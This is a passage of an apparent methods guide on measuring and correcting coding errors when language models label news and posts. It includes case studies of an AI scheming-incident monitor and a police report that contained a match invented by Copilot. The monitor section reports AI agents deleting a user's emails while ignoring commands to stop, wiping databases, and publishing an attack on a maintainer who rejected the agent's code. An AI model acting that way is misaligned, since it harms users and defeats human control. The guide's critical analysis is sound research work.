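A model can also give the expected label without following the codebook. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) looked for this in political event coding, which turns news reports into records of who did what to whom. Their codebook has 15 categories with fine distinctions. For example, announcing a hunger strike is labelled "threaten", carrying it out is "protest", and ending it after negotiations is "yield". The same distinctions matter for a union that threatens, holds or calls off a strike over the AI bill.

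He and colleagues tested four open models on 1,033 examples. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their average macro-F1 was 0.46 when they were given only the category names, 0.57 with short definitions, and 0.63 with examples and rules for difficult cases. The detailed codebook clearly helped, but the models still performed well below an older specialised system, which scored 0.82.

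The researchers then changed how they presented the detailed codebook and had the models recode 312 of the examples. Reversing the order of the entries changed 21.2% of the labels, although every name and definition stayed the same. Accuracy only went from 61.9% to 62.5% because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Neither checking accuracy alone nor repeating the original prompt would have revealed the problem. The researchers had set the models to always choose the likeliest answer, so repeated runs would have given essentially the same labels.

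In another test, He and colleagues swapped the names of the categories. For example, the definition of a protest appeared under the name "mobilize", so a coder who followed the definitions would label a hunger strike "mobilize". The models rarely followed the definitions, and their F1 was between 0.06 and 0.19 depending on the type of prompt. With neutral names such as "LABEL_1", F1 was 0.52 for the detailed codebook.

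Swapping the names had a dramatic effect, but the result is hard to interpret. Parts of the prompt still used the original names, so the models had contradictory instructions, and nobody tested the same prompt on people. Larger models may also be better at following unusual definitions. Changing the order provides stronger evidence because it left the instructions intact.

Tai and Li found that category names had a milder effect on Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. When they hid the names, its F1 for "Other" fell from 0.40 to 0.24, but its F1 for riots rose from 0.67 to 0.80. The everyday meaning of "riot" may have interfered with the model's use of the codebook's definition.

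In policy monitoring, a model that consistently misapplies a definition can still pass the ordinary tests of agreement and repeatability. Suppose a codebook reserves "opposes" for speakers who want parliament to reject the whole bill. Trained coders apply it correctly to 200 statements, labelling 100 "opposes" and 100 "does not oppose". A model ignores the definition and labels every critical statement "opposes", which adds 20 statements from groups that criticise the bill but want it passed with changes. The model agrees with the coders on 180 of the 200 statements, kappa is 0.8, and a second run a week later gives the same labels. Yet the model has overstated the opposition by a fifth, and all of its mistakes concern the groups most likely to negotiate. If those groups become more vocal one month, a chart of the model's labels may show growing opposition to the bill when opposition has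 not grown.

### Testing the model that codes the brief

For the AI bill, two people should first code a random sample independently. Their agreement provides a baseline for the model's score. If they reach an alpha of only 0.4, the codebook needs work before anyone tests a model with it.

The analyst can then add about 30 statements that the codebook would label differently from everyday language, such as criticism from groups that want the bill passed. These need a separate score because such statements may be too rare in a random sample to affect the average. A model that does well on the random sample but badly on these statements is probably not applying the codebook's definition of opposition.

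It is also cheap to rerun the model with the codebook entries in a different order, and again with neutral names in place of "supports" and "opposes", as long as the analyst replaces the names everywhere in the prompt. The number of labels that change is more informative here than overall accuracy. Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models code the texts and sending people the texts on which the models disagree. This is a good way to find ambiguous texts, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the models make, so people should also read some of the texts on which the models agree.

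Rare categories need a larger sample. If 5% of articles concern the bill, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten that do. To check whether a change to the codebook has fixed a particular mistake, Tai and Li suggest using a sample of fresh texts from the affected category. They calculate the sample size by dividing eight by the share of the category's texts that have the mistake, so a mistake that affects 8% of the texts requires about 100 fresh ones.

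## How coding errors distort trends, and how to correct them

Suppose a model sorts 10,000 articles about the AI bill each month into "hostile" and "not hostile", and the analyst charts the hostile share. Kappa and alpha measure how well the model's labels match human ones. Even when the match is good, the chart can mislead if the mistakes go mostly in one direction or are more common in some months or countries than in others.

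Two numbers describe the mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of truly hostile articles that the model labels hostile (another name for recall). Specificity is the share of the other articles that it correctly labels not hostile. Together with the true rate, they determine the apparent rate, which is the one on the chart:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

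Suppose a model labels 10,000 articles a month as hostile or not, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In March, 10% of the articles are hostile. The model flags 800 of the 1,000 hostile articles and 450 of the other 9,000, so the chart shows 12.5%. In April the true rate falls to 5%. The model flags 400 of the 500 hostile articles and 475 of the other 9,500, so the chart shows 8.75%. Hostile coverage has halved, but the chart shows a drop of only 30%. The model labelled about 94% of the articles correctly in both months.

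Now suppose the monitor also covers a second country, where the model makes more false alarms because it reads the language less well. Specificity there is 90%:

| | True rate | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country, March | 10% | 8% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| First country, April | 5% | 4% | 4.75% | 8.75% |
| Second country, March | 10% | 8% | 9% | 17% |

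In March the two countries' newspapers were equally hostile, but the second country's look about a third more hostile. Pooling the countries doesn't solve the problem, because if the second country's share of the articles grew from 20% to 60%, the combined rate would rise from 13.4% to 15.2% with no change in either country.

### Small errors in the wrong place

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, state the general condition: errors bias a result when they are correlated with the variables under study. For a comparison of two groups, their result amounts to this:

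apparent difference = true difference + difference in average error

In the table, the average error in March is 2.5 points for the first country and 7 points for the second, which produces the false gap of 4.5 points. The first country's error rises to 3.75 points in April, so a true fall of 5 points is measured as a fall of 3.75 points. The error changed even though sensitivity and specificity did not, because there were fewer hostile articles to miss.

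High accuracy limits this bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model is 99% accurate across two countries with equal numbers of articles, and all its mistakes are false positives in one of them. These mistakes create a false gap of 2 percentage points between the countries. That may not matter when measuring hostility to a bill, but it could hide a real difference in reports of AI incidents, which are a tiny share of the news.

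Ludwig and colleagues showed that the problem occurs in practice. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano label the topics of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, using several prompts, and measured how the topics related to facts about each bill's sponsor, such as party. The estimates varied greatly with both choices. In a similar test on financial news, some combinations of model and prompt reversed the direction of the estimated relationship.

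Errors can also cancel out, making an inaccurate model's overall estimate look correct. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small open models on tweets that already had trusted labels. In one set, 43% of the tweets were hate speech, and the model Zephyr's estimate was also 43.0%. But Zephyr had missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. With the same error rates, it would report about 33% if the true share fell to 20%. A second model, Mistral, labelled 75% of the same tweets hateful, so an analyst who switched from Zephyr to Mistral would see a rise of 32 percentage points even if the true share had not changed.

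All three models also underestimated opposition in tweets about abortion. The true share was 67.5%, but the models' estimates ranged from 28% to 44% with the standard prompt because they labelled too many tweets neutral. Current models are much stronger, so their errors are probably smaller. But a model that still labelled too many posts neutral would make the debate over an AI bill look calmer than it is.

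Human coders' mistakes aren't evenly spread either. Sharma and Bhatt (2026), in *Clear Messages, Ambiguous Audiences*, analysed human labels for 5,000 posts by US politicians. Average agreement was above 99%, partly because posts with only one coder counted as perfect agreement. Coders disagreed more often about Twitter posts than Facebook posts, and more often when labelling the intended audience of posts about constituency matters. An apparent difference between platforms could therefore reflect differences in how hard the posts are to code.

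### Working back from known error rates

An analyst who knows the model's sensitivity and specificity can rearrange the first equation to recover the true rate:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For March, the formula gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 ÷ 0.75 = 10%, and for April it gives 0.0375 ÷ 0.75 = 5%. For the second country, using that country's specificity, it gives 0.07 ÷ 0.70 = 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula and traces it to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

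The correction goes wrong if the analyst uses the first country's error rates for both countries. The second country's rate then comes out as (0.17 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 16%, and the false gap grows from 4.5 points before correction to 6 points after it. The division magnifies errors, especially for weak models. When sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the divisor is only 0.2, so each point of error in the apparent rate becomes 5 points in the result.

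Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which applying the same error rates to both groups reversed a conclusion. Language models graded two other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the graders' error rates differed greatly between the two models, and a correction using shared rates confidently ranked the worse model higher. Estimating error rates separately for each group avoids this bias but requires more hand-coding, and the result may still be too uncertain to use. When *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two groups separately, the difference between them could have been anything from −15 to +20 points.

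The formula also works poorly for rare events. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Even if no pairs were similar, false alarms would produce an apparent rate of 3.2%. The formula gives a negative number for any apparent rate below that, which the researchers replaced with zero. And if a model flags nothing, as happened in one test in *Catching One in Five* (2026), no formula can be used to estimate how much it missed. Either problem could affect a monitor of AI incidents.

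### Adding a hand-coded sample

The second correction doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People code a random sample of the same articles, and the analyst uses the sample to measure the model's average error. With 1 for "hostile" and 0 for "not hostile", the formula is:

corrected rate = model's average over all articles + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

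Suppose people code a typical sample of 400 of March's 10,000 articles and label 40 hostile. The model flags 32 of those 40 and 18 of the other 360, or 50 in total. The average difference between the human and model labels is (40 − 50) ÷ 400 = −2.5 percentage points. Adding this to the model's rate of 12.5% gives a corrected rate of 10%.

The model's labels help when the sample is untypical, though in this sample the human labels alone also give 10%. Suppose that by chance the sample contains 46 hostile articles, and the model flags 37 of them along with 18 of the others. The human labels alone now give 11.5%. The average difference between the human and model labels is (46 − 55) ÷ 400 = −2.25 points, so the corrected rate is 10.25%, much closer to the true rate. The model flagged a larger share of articles in the sample than in the full set, and the formula uses this difference to adjust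 for the unrepresentative sample.

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed for averages, regressions and other statistics in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They note that survey statisticians already used this version, called the "difference estimator". As long as the sample is random and the human labels are right, it works even with a bad model, though the result is less precise.

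*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami et al., 2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which applies a similar correction to text labels used in a later analysis. The method had little bias in tests on 18 text-coding tasks. It also lets people code some kinds of article more often than others, provided the analyst knows each article's chance of selection. For example, people could code one in four flagged articles and one in 50 of the rest. The analyst would then count each coded flagged article as 4 articles and each other coded article as 50. This is useful for rare topics, where a simple random sample would contain few relevant articles.

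*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for both methods: ppi_py for Python and dsl for R.

### How much the model's labels add

The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample. With *n* hand-coded articles out of *N*, the standard error of the corrected rate is:

√(variance of (human − model) ÷ *n* + variance of model labels ÷ *N*)

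For March, the standard error is √(0.0644 ÷ 400 + 0.1094 ÷ 10,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. With the hand-coded sample alone, it is √(0.09 ÷ 400), or 1.5 points. The 10,000 model labels therefore improve precision about as much as hand-coding another 120 articles would.

The gain is modest because the model mislabels 6.5% of all articles and only 10% are hostile, so its errors vary almost as much as the human labels do. The gain would be larger for a more common category. If half of the articles were hostile, the same model would reduce the standard error from 2.5 to 1.8 points. A model with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would help even more, reducing the standard error for March to about 0.7 points, which would otherwise require about 2,000 hand-coded articles.

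The PPI++ refinement gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) gives the best weight as the covariance between human and model labels divided by the variance of the model labels. For March, this weight is about 0.62 and lowers the standard error to about 1.1 points. With the right weight, the margin of error need never be larger than with the hand-coded sample alone, according to *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024). *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that precision also depends on whether the analyst keeps the model's probabilities, such as "70% likely hostile", or only its final labels.

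The first correction does worse here. If the analyst estimated sensitivity and specificity from the same 400 articles, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, higher than without the model. This correction makes more sense when the analyst has reliable error rates from a larger test on very similar texts.

Ludwig and colleagues tested the second correction on the congressional bills, whose topics trained people had already coded. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for 250 of them and estimated how topics were related to facts about the bills. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased. The corrected ones were close to the truth on average and more precise than estimates from the human labels alone. Samples of 125 labels gave similar results. The paper defines the error as model minus human, but its formula prints a plus sign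 where the text says to subtract.

Correcting a trend requires a hand-coded sample from each period, because the model's errors can change with the news. With 400 hand-coded articles a month, the margin of error on the corrected fall from 10% to 5% would be about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to show that coverage became less hostile. A fall from 10% to 8% would be too small to detect.

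### If the human labels are wrong

Both corrections move the estimate towards the rate human coders would have found. If the coders overlook a tenth of the hostile articles, the corrected rate for March will be about 9% when the true rate is 10%. Nakamura and colleagues object that some texts have no single right label. They propose reporting a range, using disagreement between models to estimate how many texts are ambiguous. As a simplified example, if several models all label the same 8% of articles hostile and disagree about another 5%, the analyst could report a rate between 8% and 13%. This range would still not account for mistakes that all the models share.

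Other researchers have tried to avoid hand-coding altogether. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines labels from at least three imperfect coders, which can all be models. In *When Predictions Become Regressors*, Canen and Enamorado (2026) address studies that use a model's labels as an explanatory variable, for example to test whether hostile coverage affects a bill's chances of passing. They split the original data, create a separate measure from each part and use the measures to correct one another.

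Ludwig and colleagues are sceptical of corrections that assume different models or prompts make independent mistakes, because models' training data overlap. A project monitoring one bill can afford to hand-code a few hundred articles, and a correction based on those requires fewer assumptions.

### Different prompts, settings and runs

A model's error rates depend on how the analyst uses it. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a protocol published in January 2026, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two business models was better. They report that small design choices shifted the answers by 12 to 85 percentage points. The largest shift came from asking the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of a company founder. One of the smaller shifts came from asking which text was better written instead of which business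 would succeed. People might also change their answers when the question changes in these ways.

Prompts with the same meaning gave more worrying results. Rearranging the clauses of the question shifted the answers by 8 to 28 points compared with other wordings, while replacing words with synonyms made little difference. GPT-4o's probability of choosing the first business ranged from 68% to 92% over 100 identical requests. In a related test, GPT-5's average score rose from 55 to 65 out of 100 when it was set to reason more. But most of these tests used a single pair of texts with no correct answer, so they show that large shifts can happen but don't measure how often they would happen with clear articles and a good codebook.

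For simple labels, the protocol recommends writing the prompt in three to five ways, running each version 20 times on each of two models from different families, and taking the majority label. This produces at least 120 answers per article, or 1.2 million for a month of 10,000 articles, so a monitor might do this only for a sample. A majority vote reduces random variation but not any bias the models share. Camuffo and colleagues therefore also recommend having experts code 5–10% of the texts when the labels are used in a statistical analysis.

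### When the choice of model decides the finding

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such choices lead to a wrong conclusion. The paper defines "LLM hacking" as when the choice of model, prompt or settings produces a false finding, whether by accident or on purpose. The study covered 37 coding tasks, 18 models and 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, the researchers checked whether the model's labels led to the same conclusion as the human labels.

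The error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so they don't measure the share of published findings that are wrong. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

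High accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half of the time. Someone who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing among models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%.

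These models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Some of the errors also come from treating statistical significance as a strict yes-or-no test. If the human labels only just show a significant difference, a few changed labels can change the conclusion, and a second group of human coders might have changed it too. Error rates were highest in these borderline cases but were still substantial elsewhere. The researchers had removed texts on which human coders disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than real monitoring.

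Baumann and colleagues are less positive about corrections than Ludwig and colleagues. In their tests, design-based supervised learning and a similar method reduced the rate of false findings to the expected level but raised the rate of missed findings by up to 60 percentage points. The two studies are compatible, because a corrected estimate can be right on average and still too uncertain to show a real difference. For an analyst, a wide margin of error is better than a false trend reported with confidence, though it may mean reporting that the month's data are inconclusive.

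Analysts can guard against picking a convenient result by choosing the model and prompt before seeing the trend, and by also publishing the results from other combinations. Readers need to know if hostility appears to rise under only one of five reasonable prompts.

### Recoding old texts when the model changes

Even an improvement in the model can create a false trend. Suppose the monitor's first model has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and in June the analyst replaces it with one that has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If the true rate of hostility stays at 10%, the rate on the chart still drops from 12.5% to 9.9%, or by about a fifth.

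After switching models, the analyst has to recode the old articles with the new model and redraw the whole series. This requires saved copies of the texts, because some pages will have changed or disappeared. If recoding everything is too expensive, the analyst can run both models on a random sample of old articles to measure the jump caused by the switch. Recoding ensures that the same model codes every month, but that model still makes errors, so the series still needs a hand-coded sample.

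A company can update a model without changing its name, so the analyst may not know that the model has changed. Camuffo and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed "audit set" of texts with known labels and testing the model on it after every version change and at regular intervals, such as every quarter. If the results get worse, the analyst should pause the monitor or return to the old version. An open model stored on the analyst's own computer won't be updated without the analyst's knowledge, but its error rates can still change as the debate does, for example when critics give the bill a new nickname that the model doesn't recognise.

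### Articles outside the collection

No correction can account for documents that the agent never collected. The hand-coded sample comes from the 10,000 collected articles, so it contains no information about any others. Suppose regional newspapers that block the agent published another 2,500 articles in March, of which 30% were hostile. The true rate for the whole press would be (1,000 + 750) ÷ 12,500 = 14%, but the corrected estimate would still be about 10%, with the same small standard error.

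A change in which articles the agent collects can also look like a change in the debate. If a hostile newspaper starts blocking the agent in April, the corrected rate will fall even if no newspaper changes its coverage. The analyst can check for this by counting the articles from each outlet every month and recalculating the trend using only the outlets that appear in every month.

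## Two cases: an AI incident monitor and a police intelligence report

Errors in searching, sourcing and coding can all occur in the same project. In the first case, researchers used language models to search social media for evidence of AI systems misbehaving. In the second, a British police force gave a safety committee a report that mentioned a football match invented by Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. A case can show that a kind of failure happens and how people missed it, but not how often it happens. Nobody has counted the Copilot answers that police used without trouble, and an error that nobody noticed would not have become a case.

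### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning those that conflict with what an AI system's users or developers want. To find examples, they searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm (such as "sabotage" or "yikes"), and included an image or a link to a shared chat.

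| Step | Method | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Keyword search of X | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening | A cheap language model, told to keep borderline posts | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 gave each post 0 to 9 for strength of evidence, with 5 as the pass mark | 895 reports |
| Merging | Software grouped reports of the same event, followed by a review of the larger groups | 698 incidents |

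The paper's abstract refers to the 183,420 posts as transcripts, but its glossary describes them as reports that "may or may not be credible". About one in 200 posts passed the scoring step.

The final 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a category that includes misaligned behaviour without concealment, so an agent that openly deletes the wrong files can count. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary incompetence could explain many of the most harmful incidents, such as deleted databases. If a policy brief cited the paper for "698 cases of AI scheming", the link would work and the page would be relevant, but the paper wouldn't support the claim.

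The best-documented incidents are still valuable. The only one to score 8 began when a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular programming library, rejected an AI agent's code submission. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the owner later released the agent's instructions, which had not asked for such a post. According to the paper, the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of the incidents that the monitor found.

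### What the search could not find

The search terms are English words, product names and emoji, so they would catch a post in Hindi mainly when it contained an emoji or a borrowed English word. The researchers excluded posts without an image or chat link, even detailed ones. They acknowledge that X over-represents technology professionals, and therefore coding agents, and under-represents uses in areas such as healthcare and education. They expect Reddit and the developer platform GitHub to contain many more incidents.

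The screening step may have lost relevant posts too. It discarded about 3.2 million posts, and the paper does not report that anyone checked a sample of them. If the cheap model was wrong about one in 5,000 of those, it lost about 640 relevant posts, compared with the 895 reports the monitor kept.

Merging matters because one story can produce many posts. For example, 112 of the 895 reports were about a single incident, in which an agent built with OpenClaw, a free tool for running AI agents, deleted a user's emails and ignored commands to stop. The software also merged some separate incidents by mistake, so the last step was a review of every group with three or more posts. The paper calls this review manual, but its software list includes Claude Opus 4.6 for the task, so the model may have done some or all of it.

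The review introduced some double counting by splitting five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents. According to the paper's descriptions, two of the posts are about the deletion of a production database, two are about a wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of destructive actions by several AI agents. The database deletion looks like one that the magazine Fortune covered in July 2025, almost three months before the study period began. A few extra incidents hardly affect a total of 698, but the monthly counts depend on when people posted, which can be long after the event.

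### A test with 52 posts

To test the scoring step, two experts scored 52 posts using the same scale as the model. Their agreement was 0.70 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Nine models then each scored the posts three times. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' consensus, at 0.77, and was the most consistent from run to run.

The paper notes that the model agreed with the consensus more closely than the two experts agreed with each other, but this comparison favours the model. The consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, which contains less individual error than one person's score. If two equally good reviewers agree at 0.70 and make independent errors, a third reviewer of the same quality should agree with their average at about 0.76. The result therefore suggests that the model was about as good as another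 expert, not better.

With only 52 posts, the true agreement could plausibly be from about 0.63 to 0.86. The researchers also used these posts to choose the best of the nine models, so part of its lead may be luck. Testing it on new posts would have given a fairer estimate.

A high weighted kappa is also weak evidence that a model reliably separates 4s from 5s, the distinction that matters most for the count. Weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 0 and 5 as 25 times as serious as one between 4 and 5, so a model could score well while often putting posts on the wrong side of the pass mark. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a pass mark of 6 would have cut the total to 182.

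False alarms are another problem, because so few posts contain real incidents. If the model wrongly passed one in 400 of the irrelevant posts, about 450 of the 895 reports would be false. A test with 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. The researchers also chose the test posts to include examples of each behaviour, so the test is weak evidence of how the model performed on the mostly irrelevant posts it scored for the monitor.

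### The fivefold rise

The monitor found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. One model scored all the posts, so a change of model can't have caused the rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also checked whether people were just talking more about the subject. The number of posts that passed screening rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI rose about 1.3-fold. If incidents had grown only as fast as the posts that passed screening, there would have been about 111 in the last 32 days.

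The researchers also modelled the daily counts over the whole period. Before controlling for the number of posts of both kinds, they estimated that incidents grew by about 47% a month. Their estimate with the controls works out at about 27%. The volume of discussion therefore seems to explain a substantial part of the growth, but not all of it.

These controls leave several other explanations possible. More people may have been using AI agents, which would produce more incidents even if the agents behaved no worse. OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during the study. The type of evidence may also have changed. A coding agent's log of a deleted folder is easier to score as clear evidence than a strange remark from a chatbot, so the share of posts that passed could have risen as people switched from chatbots to agents. A viral story can also prompt other users to post their own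 experiences. Merging removes repeated reports of the viral incident but not these new reports.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept most of this. They write that the rise could come from more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting or a greater tendency to misbehave, and that their method can't separate these causes. Measuring the tendency would require knowing how often AI systems could have misbehaved but did not, which only AI companies might be able to supply.

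Some of the posts may be fake or exaggerated, although the paper's title refers to real-world incidents. The main safeguard is the scoring prompt, which tells the model to mark down jokes, promotions, unclear context and probable mundane errors. A model can judge whether a screenshot looks plausible, but not whether the conversation took place. Links to shared chats are better evidence because they open a copy on the AI company's website. The paper doesn't report how many incidents had such a link.

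The researchers reply that some inauthentic reports may remain, and that users of the data may need to contact the people who posted them. They compare the monitor to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. No single report is fully reliable, but regulators can use a cluster of reports to decide where to look. This is a good defence of using the monitor for early warning, which can be useful despite many false alarms. It's a weaker defence of the trend, which is misleading if the number of false alarms changes from month to month.

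A little extra work would make the trend more convincing. Two people who don't know the dates could read all 384 incidents from the first and last periods and a random sample of posts that scored 3 or 4. Checking whether the 182 incidents that scored 6 or more show the same rise would also help. Until then, a brief can safely include the rise in apparent incidents on X from 65 to 319, but not the claim that AI systems became five times as likely to scheme.

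### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no away supporters in the stadium. The city council's Safety Advisory Group, which includes the emergency services, had decided to ban them after West Midlands Police recommended it. The force later gave the group a written report stating that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

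*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), an interim letter from the then head of the police inspectorate, reports that someone at the force traced the match to a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026), a report by a cross-party group of MPs, adds that the use of Copilot appears to have been unauthorised. Nobody told the chief constable about it at first.

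Several checks could have caught the error. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure, but some of the material in the report never went through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. Cooke concluded that the force had therefore not validated all of its material. The senior officer who wrote the report had approval from the force's leadership, but nobody removed the match.

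The Safety Advisory Group was another possible check. Its chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight" the group might place on it. But the Home Affairs Committee found that the group did too little to challenge the police, even though the main events in the report were on the public record. The elected police and crime commissioner, who oversees the force, did no better. He told MPs he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, and in the same session quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted that intelligence.

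### Other errors in the report

The force's case depended much more on events in Amsterdam, where there had been violence around a match between Ajax and Maccabi in November 2024. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report, including these:

| The force's report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last UK match was against West Ham | There was no such match |
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
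| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports mention one assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Some of these look like ordinary human mistakes. The chief constable later called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption". An officer had taken handwritten notes of the online meeting with Dutch police, written them up in an email and thrown the notes away, so the inspectors couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch had told the force.

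Copilot may have contributed to others. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, but its report doesn't give the source of each. The AI's role therefore went beyond one invented match, but how far is unclear.

The invented match was the easiest of these errors to expose, because anyone could check a list of fixtures. The claim about the river was harder to check and more damaging. It had some basis in a real event but presented a victim as an attacker. It also bore directly on whether Maccabi's fans were dangerous, whereas the sentence about West Ham that Cooke quotes doesn't mention any trouble at the match.

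### How much the invented match mattered

The order of events in October 2025 makes it unlikely that the invented match caused the original ban:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October | West Midlands officers speak to Dutch police |
| 7 October | The force briefs the Safety Advisory Group in person |
| 10 October | A senior officer sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam |
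| 16 October | The group decides that no away fans should attend |
| 24 October | The group meets again and receives the written report with the invented match |

The IOPC, the police conduct watchdog for England and Wales, said in August 2026 that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban. This conflicts with the dates if it refers to the original decision. But the group's chair had said the group would rely on the report to consider the issue completely afresh, so the report could have helped keep the ban in place.

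Other AI-derived claims did arrive in time to affect the original decision. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. The force didn't repeat the letter's inaccuracies when it briefed the group on 16 October, but Cooke points out that the commanders would have had them in mind when they made their recommendation.

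The force also had concerns unrelated to Copilot. It had credible intelligence of high community tension, including calls for local people to "arm themselves". It expected large protests and wanted to avoid a repeat of the disorder involving Legia Warsaw fans in 2023. The committee calls the force's assessment of Amsterdam the "tipping point" for the ban.

Both inquiries blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing view. The force consulted Dutch police but apparently not the police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. It did not speak to representatives of Birmingham's Jewish community until after it had recommended the ban. A correct answer from Copilot would not have fixed these problems. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced the recommendation.

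The sequence of requests may have made the bias worse. The group asked the force for a clearer rationale after the first meeting and for a full written report after the decision. By then the force was collecting evidence for a position it had already taken. An AI assistant is risky at this stage, because someone who wants support for a conclusion has little reason to question an answer that provides it.

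### What officials told Parliament

Jones (2025), the policing minister, wrote to the chief constable, Craig Guildford, on 24 November to ask where the force's intelligence had come from and how confident the force was in it. The Sunday Times had just reported that Dutch police disputed parts of the intelligence.

On 1 December, Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January 2026, he told the MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. On 12 January, seven weeks after the minister's request, he corrected this in a letter and apologised.

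The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". As of August 2026, the IOPC was investigating Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

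A saved record would have settled the question in minutes. For any item an AI tool supplies, an analyst can save the prompt, the full answer, the date, the tool's name and a copy of each linked page. If the answer has no link, the analyst should note that too, so that a colleague doesn't later mistake the item for an ordinary search result.

### Grading the source and the item

Intelligence analysts have a method for handling information that may be wrong. They grade the reliability of the source separately from the credibility of each item it provides. A common version, which NATO countries use, is known as the Admiralty code:

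| Source | Item |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability unknown | 6: truth unknown |

British police use a simpler scale that also records whether the source knew the information directly. The two grades are separate because reliable sources make mistakes and unreliable ones are sometimes right. The Dutch police were a good source on their own operation, perhaps a B. But the claim attributed to them that they had deployed 5,000 officers deserved a 4 or 5, because their own record of the conversation gave a figure of about 2,000.

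An analyst grading the claim about the invented match would first decide what the source is. When an AI assistant links to a page, the source is the page's publisher, and the assistant has only collected the information. The analyst would then open the page and grade the publisher. If there is no page, or the page doesn't mention the match, the only source is the assistant. Copilot had no established record of accuracy in this kind of work, so a grade of F would have been reasonable.

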